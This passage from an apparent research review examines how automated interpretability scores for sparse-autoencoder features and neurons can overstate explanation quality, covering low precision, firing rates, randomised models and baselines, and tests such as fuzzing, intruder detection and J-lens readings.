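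Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating a test with several random draws before interpreting its scores. A test passes if its ICC is at least 0.5 and its top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Their results are limited to one scorer and one layer of each model.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeating the test gives the same result, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know. Van der Ben and colleagues say they study only reliability. A clue that is present in every version of a test causes no variation, so their method cannot detect it. A scorer that only counted marks would look perfectly reliable when they reworded the explanations, because its scores would not depend on the explanations.

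Chen's controls can detect such a clue, but they do not show whether a feature would get the same score on new texts. In one of Chen's experiments, about ten passages per feature were too few to choose between explanations. The best explanation differed between halves of the same set of passages for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between the stored and clean passages.

A score can pass both kinds of check without measuring precision. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would get its near-perfect detection score on nearly every random draw of passages where the neuron doesn't activate, and a shuffled explanation would score about 0.5. But the precision of "the word 'stop'" on ordinary text would be only 10%.

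## How scoring choices shape claims that models are interpretable

Researchers average explanation scores over hundreds of units and use the averages to draw conclusions about whole models. When a unit rarely fires, testing its explanation on random texts where the unit is silent hardly penalises low precision. Some of these conclusions could therefore have been the same even if most of the explanations were too broad.

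### SAE features compared with neurons

Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features score significantly higher than neurons, but they randomly chose the test passages that don't activate the feature or neuron. Counting only the k most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' scores, but the scores stayed well below those of SAE features.

Differences in firing rate could produce part of this gap. Suppose one unit fires on 1 in 20 passages and another on 1 in 1,000. Each has an explanation that covers every passage where the unit fires and nine times as many where it doesn't.

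| Unit fires on | Explanation covers | Precision | False-alarm rate | Expected detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passage in 20 | 1 in 2 | 10% | 47% | 0.76 |
| 1 passage in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.9% | 0.995 |

The two explanations are equally imprecise, but only the first has its score lowered much. SAE features usually fire less often than neurons, so they would tend to score higher even if their explanations were equally imprecise. The improvement from making neurons sparser is consistent with this account, but also with the simpler idea that a neuron's strongest activations are easier to describe.

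Low precision probably does not explain the whole gap. An explanation of a polysemantic neuron often names one trigger and misses the others, which lowers recall, and detection measures recall well. Reporting recall and false alarms separately for each kind of unit would show how much each contributes to the gap. Neurons scored higher than SAE features on Puri and colleagues' clarity score, which is closer to a measure of precision, although the formula may favour units that are slightly active on every text.

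The evidence that larger SAEs are more interpretable than smaller ones is weaker. For Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.03 higher with 131,000 features than with 16,000. But about 30% of the larger SAE's features fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with around 10% of the smaller SAE's. Random tokens and passages are less likely to reveal false alarms in explanations of such rare features. A full test also needs about 140 activating passages per feature, 40 for the explainer and 100 for the scorer, so the averages probably leave out many of the rarest features, for which precision matters most.

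Tests that check for false alarms more directly give the opposite result. Puri and colleagues' clarity scores and Tian and colleagues' sensitivity scores both fall as SAEs grow. A gap of 0.03 is small in any case. In an audit of SAEBench, Chanin found that even the most reliable metric, a form of probing that does not use explanations, has difficulty distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

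### SAEs trained on random transformers

If explanation scores reflect what a model has learned, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing five versions of each.

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
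|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Fully re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers with 100 million tokens of web text and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them by fuzzing, and the statistic was AUROC.

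In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The control also helps rule out a trivial cause, that the scorer relied on clues in how the test places its marks. If it had, it should have done well on the control too.

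A random network can produce explainable features because it still treats each token consistently. The word "small" always enters with the same vector, and fixed random weights transform that vector in much the same way each time. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a vector x is a mixture of a few active items z, with their directions in a matrix D. Multiplying by random weights W gives:

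x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z

The same items are active as before and only their directions have changed, so an SAE can still find them. In the control, the same token gets a different vector each time, so an SAE has nothing consistent to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but leave open which effect matters more.

The result prompted a discussion titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* results. One reply argued that the scores are similar because SAEs on random weights still have features that fire on a single token, which are the easiest kind to explain. Another pointed to the random-weights experiment in which Bricken and colleagues found features for single tokens such as "span" and "file" but could make little sense of the rest.

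Heap and colleagues' own data support the single-token account. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. The entropy is zero if the feature fires on only one token. Entropy rises in later layers of trained models, but it is lower in randomised models and does not rise in the same way. Some features of the trained 6.9B model have both high entropy and a high score, so a good explanation can cover a pattern spread over many tokens. In randomised models, features with higher entropy tend to have lower scores.

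Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar pattern in 27 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token, and averaged the best score that any of three explanation methods reached.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 91.6% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 89.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 79.0% |
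| Below 10% | 5 | 76.7% |

The groups are small, but an average over many features evidently depends on how many of them respond mainly to one token.

Heap and colleagues also found that scores rise with model size in every version except the control. Their SAEs grow with the model, and they suggest that this makes features more specific and therefore easier to classify. A larger SAE can therefore score higher even when the underlying model is random, which weakens the case that larger SAEs recover more of what a model has learned. They conclude only that average scores do not show whether SAEs find learned features.

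### Whether a stricter precision test would separate them

Heap and colleagues show a few sampled features with their strongest examples, and many of the explanations are far broader than the examples suggest. The explanations here are shortened.

| Version | Token in the strongest examples | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | "trainers" | People who train others, units of measurement, and abbreviations |
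| Embeddings kept | "small" | Adjectives of size, or nouns described by their size |
| Embeddings kept | "tasks" | Nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs |
| Fully re-randomised | "Stark" | People or entities with authority over something |
| Trained | "Development" | Economic concepts, development and business |

If the second feature fires only on "small", its explanation wrongly covers "large" and "tiny". Fuzzing with random wrong marks would seldom reveal this. Low precision could therefore have helped the random models reach their high scores, but the explanation of the trained model's "Development" feature has the same fault. A test with near misses would probably lower the scores of both the random and trained models.

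Better explanations could even give the random models higher scores than the trained ones. If a feature fires on the word "small" in any context, "the word 'small'" describes it briefly and exactly, and would pass the strictest precision test. Features of trained models more often depend on context. The invented "stop" feature fires only after "don't" or "can't", so its explanation has to describe more and can be wrong in more ways.

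A more promising comparison would ask how much an explanation adds to a list of tokens:

gain = F1 of the explanation − F1 of the best list of single tokens

For the "small" feature, the list already has an F1 of 1, so the gain is zero. For the "stop" feature, the list contains only "stop" and has an F1 of 0.18 on ordinary text. The correct explanation gains 0.82, and the broad explanation "the word 'stop'" gains nothing. The calculation needs precision on ordinary text because the list would already have a detection score of 0.999 with random silent passages, leaving almost no room for a gain. Separating learned features from token features therefore requires both a stricter precision test and a baseline for tokens.

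Effects on the output offer another way to separate them. In what Paulo and colleagues call intervention scoring, they amplify a feature while the model writes and measure how much more likely the resulting text makes the explanation:

score = average log p(z | amplified text) − average log p(z | ordinary text)

Intervention scoring uses the probability p that a scorer assigns to an explanation z. It compares interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one could make the model repeat a single word, which is trivial to explain. In Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from a randomly initialised SAE. This comparison randomised the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Intervention scores also had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which suggests that the two measure different properties of a feature.

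### SAEs with parts fixed at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds. They trained three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions.
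- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random initial weights, so training can change only each feature's threshold for firing and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens of training text. The explanation scores covered 200 features sampled from each SAE. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of the passages where it fired most strongly. A separate copy used the description to classify 50 passages where the feature fired at varying strengths and 50 random passages where it didn't fire, and the score was the copy's accuracy. In the BatchTopK design, the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88.

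The table gives other results for the same design. Probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative feature for a concept. Causal editing measures how well swapping features between prompts changes one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
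| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues put it rather strongly when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three training runs of each.

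The explanation score of 0.88 is also less surprising because explanations describe when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen version's encoder is fully trainable. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that this version's directions have almost no chance of coming close to any particular direction in the model, but an explanation score doesn't measure how close those directions are. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline because its firing patterns come from random weights. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

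That 30% still matters because a random direction in a trained model's vector space can have an explanation that passes the test fairly well. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues found readable patterns for random directions in BERT.

Low precision could also hide a difference between the fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs. Suppose a feature from each fires on one passage in 1,000, and both explanations have a recall of 80%. If one explanation has a precision of 80% and the other 10%, their expected scores are 0.900 and 0.896. The test would need tens of thousands of passages to distinguish two such features. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that the explanations are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues did not use near misses, which might show a larger gap between the two SAEs, or none.

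Korznikov and colleagues' experiment on artificial data uses no explanations. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features, with a wide range of frequencies as in real models, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well without finding the features that produced them. They present their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and propose requiring new designs to clearly beat the frozen baselines.

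### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that neurons had been interpretable all along. He judges that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have a single main function. In preliminary audits, he also found about 7% with two related functions and 2% to 4% that he cannot yet explain. He contrasts this with 2023, when only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons counted as interpretable by OpenAI's most generous measure.

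The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 1.7% appears to refer to the 5,203 neurons whose explanations captured more than half the variance in a simulation test. A neuron could fail that test because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation or predicted firing on the wrong tokens, even if a person could see a single theme in its firings. The 90% comes from judgements about whether a neuron's firings belong together. The models also differ, so the increase from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in model, method and standard.

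Cammarata acknowledges how much the number depends on how far the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. In smaller samples, when he considers only strong activations, about 97% of neurons do not look like arbitrary mixtures. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the number as precise.

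The claim does not require predicting when the neuron fires, so low precision could not have produced the 90% in the way it can inflate a detection score. But the claim also does not show whether precision is high, since a neuron whose firings all concern the *Titanic* may be silent on most mentions of the ship. Grouping a neuron's triggers under a broad heading also makes it easier to conclude that the neuron has one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He regards this as one function that developed in stages, but an auditor who knew only the final triggers might count two.

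### Goodfire's tests of neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested AI agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If their detection test used equal numbers of activating and random passages, the judge model's 95% accuracy would be compatible with almost any precision. The table assumes a neuron that fires strongly on one in 100 ordinary passages.

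| The judge's errors | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Half misses, half false alarms | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| All false alarms | 100% | 10% | 9% |

In one simulation test, researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with predictions based on its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The measure usefully weights errors by their effect on the model. However, it covers the neuron's high-activation range, so it gives limited evidence about false alarms on texts where the neuron is quiet.

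The agents also wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real triggers, but weak evidence of precision, because one success is enough to set a record. If only one in ten texts written from a description activated the neuron, 20 attempts would still include at least one success 88% of the time.

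The focus on strong activations probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Paulo and colleagues. Suppose a description fits all of the passages in a neuron's top decile of activations but only 30% of those in the other nine. Assuming no false alarms, testing it on passages from every decile gives a recall of 37% and a detection score of 0.69, while testing it on the top decile alone gives a score of 1.0. Tigges and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the model depends most on strong activations. They found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%.

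Experts are groups of neurons, and a router sends each token to only a few experts. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sends them. In two models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens first. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token.

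Routing also affects precision. If a model's router sends a third of all mentions of Colorado to one expert, and a neuron in that expert fires on every one it receives, the description "Colorado" has a precision of 100% on the expert's own tokens and 33% on all text. Either figure can be useful, but only the second predicts how often the neuron fires on mentions of Colorado in ordinary text.

A different criticism concerns the choice of corpus. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations matter most when they predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing explanations on nonsense text, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether they predict the model's behaviour better than a baseline of simply reading the prompt.

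### Judging neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, avoid much of the difficulty with input descriptions by looking at outputs. They use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to interpret the fixed vector that each neuron adds. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to find which concepts a model's internal vectors carry partway through its layers. The J-lens averages, over many positions in text, how small changes in the internal vector affect later computation. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey have developed a version that removes much of it.

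Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also switched neurons off and moved neurons' outputs to other layers. An output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens and on what counts as unrelated. It does not depend on predicting when a neuron fires, so broad descriptions of inputs could not have produced it. It also measures something narrower than a detection score does, because someone who knows that a neuron adds the token "John" still doesn't know which texts will make it do so.

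*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether information about what individual neurons represent is useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for particular concepts, using the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, its automated description and its J-lens readings. At detecting harmful text, the chosen neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or similarity, but they usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

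Low precision in a neuron's explanation would count against the neuron in this test, because a neuron that fired on only a few of the texts about its harmful subject would miss the rest. The comparison with keyword search also shows whether the neuron adds anything to a list of words. But the researchers selected these neurons for the task, so the results do not show what share of all neurons have accurate descriptions. A model may contain a good detector for each of 100 subjects and still have hundreds of thousands of neurons that nobody can describe.

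Arora and colleagues support the return to neurons for a different reason. They find that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Sparsity means that fewer units need explaining for a given prompt, but it doesn't show that a short sentence can explain each one.

### Scoring units without an explanation

A low explanation score may be due to the explainer, the scorer or the unit. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposes a way to remove the explainer. In its intruder test, a judge reads several texts on which a unit fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. No one writes a description, so the score depends on whether the judge can see that the firing texts belong together. The paper also proposes a version that compares the texts' embeddings.

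Suppose a test shows four texts that make a neuron fire and one intruder that doesn't, so that guessing finds the intruder 20% of the time. If the neuron is polysemantic, with four unrelated and equally common triggers, all four firing texts share a trigger in only 1 in 64 tests. In most of the others, at least one firing text looks as out of place as the intruder. If one trigger instead accounts for 90% of the firings, all four texts share it in 66% of tests. The intruder test therefore gives direct evidence of whether a unit has one main meaning.

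Intruder detection measures little about precision, because it involves no explanation that could cover too many texts. The "stop" feature would score equally well if it fired on every "stop" rather than only on "don't stop", since a random intruder would almost never contain the word. An intruder about a bus stop would be a harder test of whether the judge can recognise the boundary between "don't stop" and other uses. The usual test also wouldn't separate trained models from random ones, because a judge can easily tell four passages containing "small" from a fifth without it.

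If the firing texts in an intruder test all come from the strongest activations, the test doesn't cover whatever makes the unit fire weakly. The sensitivity measure by Tian and colleagues also works without an explanation. It complements the intruder test by checking whether new texts of the same kind activate the unit.

### Three claims behind one average

Readers can take an average score to mean three different things: that a sentence about a unit is accurate, that the unit has one meaning, or that people can understand the model. The table shows three cases that a perfect scorer would give almost the same detection score if the silent texts were chosen at random.

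| Unit and explanation | Detection score | Sentence is accurate | Unit has one meaning | Training produced the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random model's "small" feature: "the word 'small'" | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The "stop" feature: "the word 'stop'" | 0.999 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A neuron with four triggers: all four, joined by "or" | 1.00 | Yes | No | Yes |

A low score is also ambiguous. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers explain the 27 features using experiments as well as activating texts. The researchers' explanations averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for the default explanations from EleutherAI's library, delphi. For one feature, delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%.

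Parkhamchuk and Payne take the low human scores as weak evidence that the quality of SAE features limits the scores, but this example suggests another cause. The human explanation covers everything that delphi's does, and random passages seldom contain "thus far" or "to date". A scorer that applied both explanations correctly should have scored them almost equally, so the 38-point gap probably reflects how the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, handled a more complicated sentence. Choosing explanations by such a score would favour short ones that leave out exceptions. An agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to investigate features showed this tendency, and its explanations became more like delphi's as the researchers adjusted its instructions.

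Understanding a model depends on understanding many units at once. If a behaviour involves 20 units and each description predicts its unit correctly 90% of the time, all 20 predictions are right only 12% of the time, assuming independent errors. inneratom-ai estimates that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. If descriptions were right for 95% of these neurons, they would still be wrong for about 14,000 per token.

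Many of those errors may be harmless, so counting them does not show whether the descriptions explain the model. Replacing units with predictions made from their explanations tests this more directly. When Paulo and Belrose did this for a whole layer of Pythia 160M, the model performed about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. Goodfire's simulation test gave a much better result, but it tested the strong activations of individual neurons. A test that replaced many neurons together, on ordinary text and with false alarms included, would come closer to showing whether the descriptions explain the model.
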